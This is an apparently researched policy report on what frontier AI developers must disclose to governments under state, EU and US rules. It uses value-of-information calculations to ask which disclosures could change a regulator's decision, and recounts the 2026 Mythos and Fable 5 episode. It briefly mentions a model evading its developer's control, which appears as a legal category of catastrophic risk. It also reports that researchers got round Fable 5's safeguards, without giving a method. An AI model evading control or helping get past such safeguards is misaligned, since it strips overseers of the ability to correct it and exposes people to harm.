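# Which Disclosures by Frontier AI Developers Could Trigger a Government Decision

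## What frontier AI developers must tell governments

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, several governments have asked or required these companies to report how much computing they used to train their models, which dangerous tasks the models can carry out, how they guard the models, and what has gone wrong. Most of the rules are new. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the current US federal scheme dates from June 2026.

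"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have mostly used a measurable proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. They put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, together with its affiliates', passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. The US federal scheme uses a model's skill at hacking instead of compute. Seemingly small differences like these have held up legislation before, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

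### Why governments have to ask

A developer trains a model over weeks or months, and outsiders may not know the model exists until the developer announces it. The developer's own staff run the first tests and may use the model inside the company well before any release. The model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on servers that only the company can inspect, and anyone who copies them has the model. Even after release, the public version usually has safeguards, such as refusals and filters, that keep users away from its dangerous capabilities, so a poor result in an outsider's test may reflect the safeguards rather than the underlying model.

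AI companies also hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The study describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. It proposes that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, that public bodies check the claims, and that later policy draw on what this reveals. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Both support gathering evidence, but neither settles what an official should do when a worrying report comes in.

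Developers can inform governments in several ways, which differ in who can check the information. If a company finds that its new model can break into corporate networks, it can publish the finding. This lets researchers and rivals scrutinize it but may also help attackers. The state laws therefore let a developer redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

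The developer can instead report the finding in confidence to a named office. The state laws exempt such reports from public-records requests, so the developer can be more specific, but no outsider can then contradict it. In either case, the government relies on the developer's account. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

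Government testing reduces that reliance because officials run the model themselves. It requires access to the model and staff who know how to test it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not cover every frontier company or make the testing transparent to the public.

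### The reporting laws compared

California was the first state to act. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025; *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AI legislation database AGORA, contains the full text. New York passed its own act the same year and then rewrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The operative text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it is the first US state AI law to require developers to hire independent auditors.

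The three acts share most of their vocabulary. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A "frontier AI framework" is the developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces such risks. A "transparency report" accompanies each new model and, for large developers, summarises the risk assessments and their results.

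The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act and the voluntary federal scheme. "Internal use" means a developer's use of a model inside the company.

| Scheme | Who reports | What, and how soon | To whom | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers. Only large ones owe a framework and summaries of internal-use risk | Critical safety incidents: 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Internal-use summaries: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Transparency report: no later than release | Office of Emergency Services. Urgent incidents go to any suitable authority. The framework and transparency report go to the public | Review incidents; pass incident reports to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies; publish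 anonymised yearly information. The Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Incidents: 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Internal-use summaries: every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts. Statement of identity and ownership: every two years. Framework and transparency report as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | Review incidents; pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies; write rules and consider further reporting duties. The Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
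| Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act, mostly in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours as above. Internal-use summaries: every three months, or on an agreed schedule. Statement of identity and ownership: yearly. From 2028, a framework and a yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General for incidents and audits; the public | Review incidents and pass the reports on, as in California; request access to the redacted audit report. Penalties as in New York |
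| European Union: AI Act, duties on these models since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | Notice that a model meets the criterion: two weeks. Serious incidents: without undue delay. Technical documentation: on request | European Commission, through its AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Demand documents; test the model; require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
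| United States: Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners | Federal agencies; the National Security Agency sets the threshold | Assess the model's cyber capabilities; help choose the partners that get early access. The order creates no power to license models or block their release |

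The last column varies most. None of the three state acts lets the office that receives a report delay or withdraw a model because of the report's contents. Developers are penalized for failing to report or for making false statements, so truthfully reporting an alarming finding does not itself break a rule. Such a report could lead to a penalty in one indirect way, because a large developer must also comply with its own framework. If the framework promises to hold back a model above some level of danger, a report that the model has passed that level could give the Attorney General a case. How useful this is depends on what the developer chose to promise. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must report incidents too.

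New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. This requirement resembles a licence, but neither act makes filing conditional on a model's safety. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's power to write rules could matter more in the long run, because it allows the new office to consider asking for further information without new legislation.

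Illinois adds a review by an outside auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The audit covers whether the developer did what the act and its own framework require, so an auditor could find a developer fully compliant and still consider its model dangerous.

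All three states can also designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead of the state's. New York would still require a copy of each incident report when the developer sends it to the federal government. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

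The European Commission is the only recipient in the table that can order a model off the market. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft. It must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of compute it used, and give this to the AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets more detailed requirements for companies that sign it, including fixed deadlines for incident reports and a model report to the AI Office by the time of release. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which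 the Commission could enforce these duties.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal scheme in the United States rests on an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is mainly about cyber defence. It does not define its central term, "covered frontier model". Agencies were to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the Director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, was to decide how capable a model must be to count as one.

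A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. This is meant to let defenders use a strong hacking model before attackers have anything comparable. A test result can therefore lead to early access and patching, but not to a halt. The order expressly rules out reading its deployment section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

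Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed two days later that the framework was final but described none of its contents. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers. Despite the order's disclaimer, Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Congressional Research Service had the opposite concern in July, that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

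### The earlier federal reporting duty

Federal reporting was compulsory for a little over a year. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting provisions relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president steer industry for national defence and collect information from companies for that purpose. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a powerful "dual-use foundation model".

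The companies had to describe their current and planned training activities and how they protected them. They had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were secured. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. The provisional threshold was 10^26 operations, a figure the states later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

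In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel such reports, particularly safety test results. After a pilot survey, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a rule that September to require regular reports. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any qualifying training run or cluster under way or planned for the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The rule never became final, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

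Little is known about what officials did with the reports in the meantime. The department did not publish them, and no federal decision is publicly known to have depended on one. This is only weak evidence that the reports were useless, because confidential reports tend to inform confidential decisions and the scheme had little time to run. But the one compulsory federal attempt left almost no record to help later lawmakers judge which of its questions were worth asking.

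California's lawmakers wrote in the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that incident reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The New York State Senate text has nearly the same sentence, but with only "monitor effectively" and no mention of responding. A disclosed variable is a figure or statement about a model or its developer that reaches a government. It becomes a trigger when a reading of it leads the government to act differently than it otherwise would. Developers already send, or soon will send, many disclosed variables to California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US federal government. Could any of them be triggers?

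## How to test whether a disclosed figure could change a decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a standard way to answer that question. A piece of information is worth the improvement a decision-maker can expect from having it before choosing. For example, in *A Value for Information*, a paper the CIA declassified in 1996, Max Oldham asked whether it was more valuable to know the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or of Soviet missile interceptors. The answer affected which intelligence systems the government should buy.

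Ronald Howard set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. He calculated the most the company should pay to learn the lowest competing bid before submitting its own. This is its average profit if it learns the figure and adjusts its bid, minus the profit it can expect if it bids without knowing the figure. If the company would submit the same bid whatever the lowest competing bid was, the information is worth nothing to it.

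A government will either act on an AI model or leave it alone, whether or not the developer sends a report. The report is useful for that decision only if it could change what the government does.

### The decision threshold

Take a regulator that can either allow a model's release or delay it until the developer has fixed any dangerous flaw. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous model goes out, and C the cost of a delay, which is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. Allowing the release has an expected loss of p × L. Delaying it costs C and, if the delay averts the whole loss, nothing more. Delay is therefore the cheaper choice when p is above

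p* = C / L

This is the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which acting costs less, in expectation, than not acting.

Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited*, a paper on medical decision-making, builds on a model that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. In that model, the threshold for treatment is H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. For the regulator, H is C, and B is L − C, because delaying a dangerous model saves L but still costs C. The threshold is therefore C / L again.

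Setting the threshold is partly a value judgement. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that the threshold for treatment depends on how ill the patient is, because withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient, and on how much weight each doctor and patient gives to the risks. Researchers have tried several times to measure this threshold without agreeing on a method, and AI regulators have even less experience to draw on.

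### Perfect and imperfect information

Write a for an action, s for the true state of affairs (here, dangerous or safe) and loss(a, s) for what follows. Without further information, the regulator picks the action with the lowest expected loss given its prior, which is its initial estimate of p. If it could learn the truth first, it would pick the best action for each state. The average saving is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

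EVPI = min_a E[loss(a, s)] − E[min_a loss(a, s)]

E means the average weighted by probability, and min_a means the smallest value among the available actions. The regulator chooses before finding out in the first term and after finding out in the second.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for people who model health policies, describes the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as an upper bound on the expected gains from new information. A test that costs more than the EVPI is therefore not worth running, however good it is.

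Real tests make mistakes. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which first appeared in 1961 and came out again in 2000, helped to popularise a measure for imperfect data, the expected value of sample information (EVSI). If x is a reading that the test might give, then

EVSI = min_a E[loss(a, s)] − E_x[ min_a E[loss(a, s) | x] ]

The inner average uses the regulator's updated probabilities after it sees x. The outer average, E_x, covers all possible readings, weighted by how likely each is. The regulator can therefore estimate EVSI before deciding whether to demand a test.

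If the same action is best after every possible reading, EVSI is zero. The second term is then that action's expected loss averaged over the readings, which equals its expected loss before the test, and this is also the first term. The information therefore has no value for that decision, even if it is accurate and changes the regulator's beliefs a good deal.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. Allowing the release of a dangerous model causes a loss of 100. A delay causes a loss of 4 but prevents the loss of 100, so delaying is better when the probability of danger is above 4 / 100, or 4%. The regulator's prior is 2%, so it allows the release and accepts an expected loss of 2% × 100 = 2. If it could learn whether each model was dangerous, it would delay only the dangerous 2%, for an average loss of 2% × 4 = 0.08. Perfect information is therefore worth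 2 − 0.08 = 1.92.

Now suppose the developer must share the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. The evaluation flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of safe ones (its false positive rate). Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe, so the evaluation flags 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 14% chance of being dangerous (16 in 114). This is above the threshold, so the regulator delays the model. Of the 886 models without a flag, four are dangerous, or about 0.45%, so the regulator lets them all proceed.

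The 114 delays account for a loss of 456, and the four missed models for 400. The total is 856, or 0.856 per model. The evaluation therefore reduces the expected loss per model from 2 to 0.856. That reduction of 1.144 is about 60% of the value of perfect information, even though most of the flagged models are safe.

A report of training compute can leave the release decision unchanged. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and all 20 are above the reporting line, but so are 90% of the safe models. Of the 902 models above the line, only 2.2% are then dangerous, and the regulator still allows them. It also allows the models below the line, which are all safe. The report therefore has no value for the release decision, though the regulator could still use it as a screen, an easy first test for choosing which models to examine more closely.

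Even a good test can lose its value if the result comes too late. Suppose the result arrives when a delay would avert only a fifth of the loss, perhaps because someone has already copied the model's weights. If f is the share of the loss that a delay averts, the threshold becomes C / (f × L), which is now 4 / 20, or 20%. A flagged model's 14% risk is below that, so it no longer justifies a delay, and the evaluation is worth 0. More generally, the evaluation is worth 1.6f − 0.456 if f is above about 28.5%, and nothing below that. If a delay averts half the loss, the evaluation is still worth 0.344.

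Whether a result could change the decision also depends on the regulator's prior, its probability estimate before seeing the result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how an imperfect test splits a doctor's single threshold for treatment in two. Below the lower threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat even after a negative result. For the invented evaluation, the thresholds are priors of about 0.5% and 15.8%. A regulator whose prior lies outside that range would make the same decision whatever the evaluation showed.

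No regulator will know these quantities precisely, but rough estimates may be enough. With the other numbers fixed, the evaluation could change the decision for any loss between about 29 and 886. An official who knows only that the loss is in that range can still conclude that the evaluation has some value.

Outside the range, the ranking of the two disclosures can reverse. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.4%, and the regulator would delay every model by default. The evaluation would be worth nothing, because a model that passed would still have a 0.45% chance of being dangerous and the regulator would still delay it. The compute reading would be worth 0.392, because it would spare the 9.8% of models below the line a needless delay.

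*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment, or source of information, is more informative than another if it lets a decision-maker do at least as well whatever the possible losses. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second experiment's results by randomly blurring the first's. If there are only two possible states, such as dangerous and safe, this is the only case in which it holds.

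Anyone with a developer's full test results could write a one-line summary of them, so the full results are always at least as useful as the summary, leaving aside the effort of reading them. Many pairs of disclosures cannot be ranked this way, including the evaluation and the compute reading above. A government therefore cannot sensibly rank the disclosures it might ask for until it has decided what it wants to use them for.

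### The five tests

The ways in which information can lose its value suggest five questions to ask about a real disclosure.

1. Could a reading change the decision? The compute figure failed because the regulator would allow the release on either reading. Before asking for a figure, an official can list the readings it might take and write the resulting action next to each. If the actions are all the same, the figure cannot be a trigger for that decision.

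2. Does it arrive in time? Speed can matter more than precision. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compared hypothetical methods for testing the toxicity of chemicals by how much each correct regulatory decision would cost. A fivefold cut in a test's duration or cost could affect the choice of method more than a fivefold cut in its uncertainty. Uncertainty became about as important when regulators had to distinguish between small differences in risk. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, also treat a test's duration as something to weigh against its uncertainty and cost.

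3. Can officials interpret it? In the example, a flag means a 14% chance of danger because the false positive rate is 10%. If the rate were above about 39%, a flagged model would stay below the 4% threshold. An official who learns only that a test flagged the model, and nothing about the test's error rate, cannot tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

4. Can anyone check it? Suppose developers hide half of the flags on dangerous models and report honestly on safe ones. The evaluation's value falls from 1.144 to 0.376. If they hide three-quarters, a reported flag means only a 3.9% chance of danger, and the evaluation is worth 0. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, give a historical example of the problem: ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming quite accurately while the company publicly described climate projections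 as uncertain.

5. Does the government have a legal power to act? The formulas compare the available actions. If the regulator can only allow a release, there is nothing to compare, and even perfect information is worth 0. The state offices that receive reports are in this position, since they cannot delay a model. Delay is not the only useful power, however. An agency that can warn hospitals and power companies about a new hacking model has a real choice to make, and a report could change it.

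All five questions are ways to check whether a figure would change the best action, but the problems they reveal have different remedies. An earlier deadline can fix a late report and an audit can help with one that nobody trusts, but neither helps an office that has no power to act.

### The case for disclosure without a trigger

Supporters of disclosure laws can fairly object that the laws' benefits should not be judged by a single release decision. Bommasani and colleagues wrote their study at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, after he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047. They took the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late from an international scientific report on AI safety, and in response they proposed passing laws that produce evidence for later ones.

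Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of how much major developers disclose publicly, on which the average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models after release. They expected more disclosure to help governments buy AI systems, design policy and enforce rules with limited resources. They also expected it to change how developers behave, because a company with poor safety practices will stand out if companies have to publish their practices and somebody verifies them.

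The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) is by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047. It proposes that developers announce when a model first reaches a major new capability, and that they publish their safety cases, which explain why a model will not cause a catastrophe. Scientists and the public could criticise a safety case, but no regulator would have to approve it. The two feared that a badly informed public might otherwise pass "clueless laws", or do nothing when it should act.

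There is still little evidence that disclosures have improved later laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But both states enacted their final versions within about six months of SB 53 taking effect, before California could have learned much from the reports. This shows that a disclosure law can spread to other states, but it is weak evidence that legislators use what developers disclose.

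The argument is sound, though, and it fits within the theory. These benefits come out as zero in the calculation for a single release because it covers only one choice by one regulator. The same method can also cover a legislature's choice of law and a developer's choice of how carefully to test its models.

### How to count the slower benefits

*Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure*, a Dutch study, shows how health economists usually value research that will affect many future patients. It calculates the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for one patient and multiplies it by the number of people who could benefit over five years, from about 53,000 in the first year to 61,000 in the last. It then discounts the result by 4% a year.

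A government could value a disclosure's effect on later laws in a similar way:

slower value = q × V × (n1/(1 + r) + n2/(1 + r)² + …)

Here q is how much the disclosures raise the probability of a better rule, V is the gain from that rule in each later decision, n1, n2 and so on are the numbers of decisions the rule affects in each year, and r is the discount rate.

In the invented example, suppose two years of compute reports, along with whatever officials learn by studying them, raise by 10 percentage points the chance that a legislature requires the evaluation described above. The evaluation is worth 1.144 per release, ignoring what it costs to run. If the new rule then covers 20 releases a year for five years, and the discount rate is 4%, the reports are worth about 9.4. That is a little more than the cost of two delays, even though the disclosure was worth 0 in every individual release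 decision. If the law takes five years to arrive instead of two and is out of date by the end of the seventh year, the reports are worth about 3.5. A long wait reduces their value more when technology changes fast, because any lesson stays useful for less time.

Deterrence needs a different calculation because its benefit does not depend on the regulator learning anything. Suppose developers take more care because they will have to report, and the share of dangerous models falls from 2% to 1.5%. The expected loss per release then falls from 2 to 1.5, a gain of 0.5 even if the regulator never acts. The evaluation alone is worth 1.144, but combined with deterrence the total is 1.258, less than the sum of 1.644, because there are fewer dangerous models for it to detect.

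A developer may also run fewer tests if it expects a bad result to cause it trouble. Free information can therefore have a negative expected value when other people change their behaviour in response, although it never can for a lone decision-maker, who can ignore it.

Expertise is valuable if it helps officials read later reports correctly. Suppose staff who have studied many evaluations learn to recognise half of the false alarms, so that the effective false positive rate falls from 10% to 5%. Their experience then reduces the expected loss per release by 0.196, from 0.856 to 0.66. The government gets this benefit only if it keeps those staff and lets them apply what they know to a decision.

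The inputs to these calculations are guesses, so a supporter could choose values that justify almost any reporting duty. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that transparency can become "transparency washing", a substitute for more substantial change. One safeguard is to ask supporters to name the later decision the reports would inform, who will make it and by when, and which findings would lead to a different law. If the legislature would pass the same law whatever the reports contained, the reports have no value for that decision either.

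## What governments can do about a model, and what moved them in 2026

A government's options after a worrying report depend on its legal powers and on how far it will go without clear legal authority. In rough order of severity, it can ask the developer for more information, test the model itself, warn likely targets and help them strengthen their defences, attach conditions to a release, restrict who may use the model, or order the developer to shut it down. It can also pass a new law, which usually takes longest but binds every developer.

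The table shows where four governments stood in late 2026. "By agreement" means that the developer can refuse.

| Action | US federal government | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more | By agreement, since the end of the 2023 order that compelled reports | The law fixes what developers must report; the Attorney General can pursue breaches | Yes | By agreement |
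| Test the model | By agreement | By agreement | Yes | By agreement |
| Warn and harden | Yes; can also order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attach conditions to release | No licensing law, but officials have negotiated conditions | No, though a large developer must keep to its own published framework | No approval before release; can require a provider to reduce a risk | No |
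| Restrict access | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | No | Yes, within the EU market | No law specific to AI |
| Order a shutdown | No express power, but export controls had this effect in June 2026 | No | Can require withdrawal or recall from the EU market | No, only proposals |
| Legislate | Congress | State legislature, unless federal law overrides it | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Parliament |

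The UK has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, depends on developers' cooperation. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and works in much the same way.

General laws on exports or emergencies may give governments broader powers than any rule written for AI. The June order creates no licensing power, but it leaves intact the powers that other laws give federal agencies, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

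### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office carries out most of the work. Under Article 91 it can demand a provider's documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Before an evaluation, it must consult a board of national representatives. It can evaluate a model only if the documents were insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists.

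Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with a request or refuses access for an evaluation. The provider has a right to be heard before any fine.

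An EU official with an alarming test result can therefore decide whether to use this power. It applies only to models on the EU market, so a model that only American companies can use may not be covered. A provider also does not need permission before a release. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

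Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source code that experts had studied for decades, and combine them into working attacks without human help. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. About 40 more companies got access after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

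Anthropic disclosed at the launch that it had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with federal officials, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure that the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported. Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together amid rising fear* reports that officials in Canada and Britain also met bankers, whose old computer systems make them easy targets.

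So the first official response was a warning. It needed no special legal power, and it was worth giving because few people could yet use the model.

Outside confirmation came quickly from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview and called it a "step up" from earlier models. The institute found that the model could exploit poorly defended systems and expected more models like it, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Canadian broadcaster CP24 (2026). Meanwhile, the European Commission was talking to Anthropic about models the company had not released in Europe. On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

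After issuing warnings, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Within days it was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called Mythos the first model to cause panic and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since matched it.

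In late May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony for the order, then called the ceremony off after some last-minute phone calls (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). President Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. Tech Policy Press describes a split within the administration behind the reversal. Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, saw Mythos as a national security emergency. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", and his allies in venture capital wanted to protect a competitive asset from regulation. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

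Some of the planning for the order predated Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports, citing one source, that a framework for testing AI systems bought by government was in the works before Mythos. Mythos still seems to have had a large influence, because the order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities and the order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, features that a general testing plan would not obviously have included.

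### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next dispute began over who had access. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that it wanted to admit to Project Glasswing, and the administration approved the list. The *Washington Post*, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The company named in press reports denied any link.

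Officials asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access, and it did. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had threatened export controls over this access, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before the next model came out.

That release came on 9 June, when Anthropic launched two versions of one new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026).

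Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They referred him to Bessent, and the two spoke that day. The warning may not have been accidental, because Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* also mentions warnings from other companies.

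On 12 June officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own staff, use either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone worldwide that evening.

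Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The organizations were all American, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, so cyber defenders in allied countries still had no access to it. The controls on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

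### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never one this broad.

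Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds he claimed. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

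The law firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for the second ground. But the regulation applies to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence services could use the models for.

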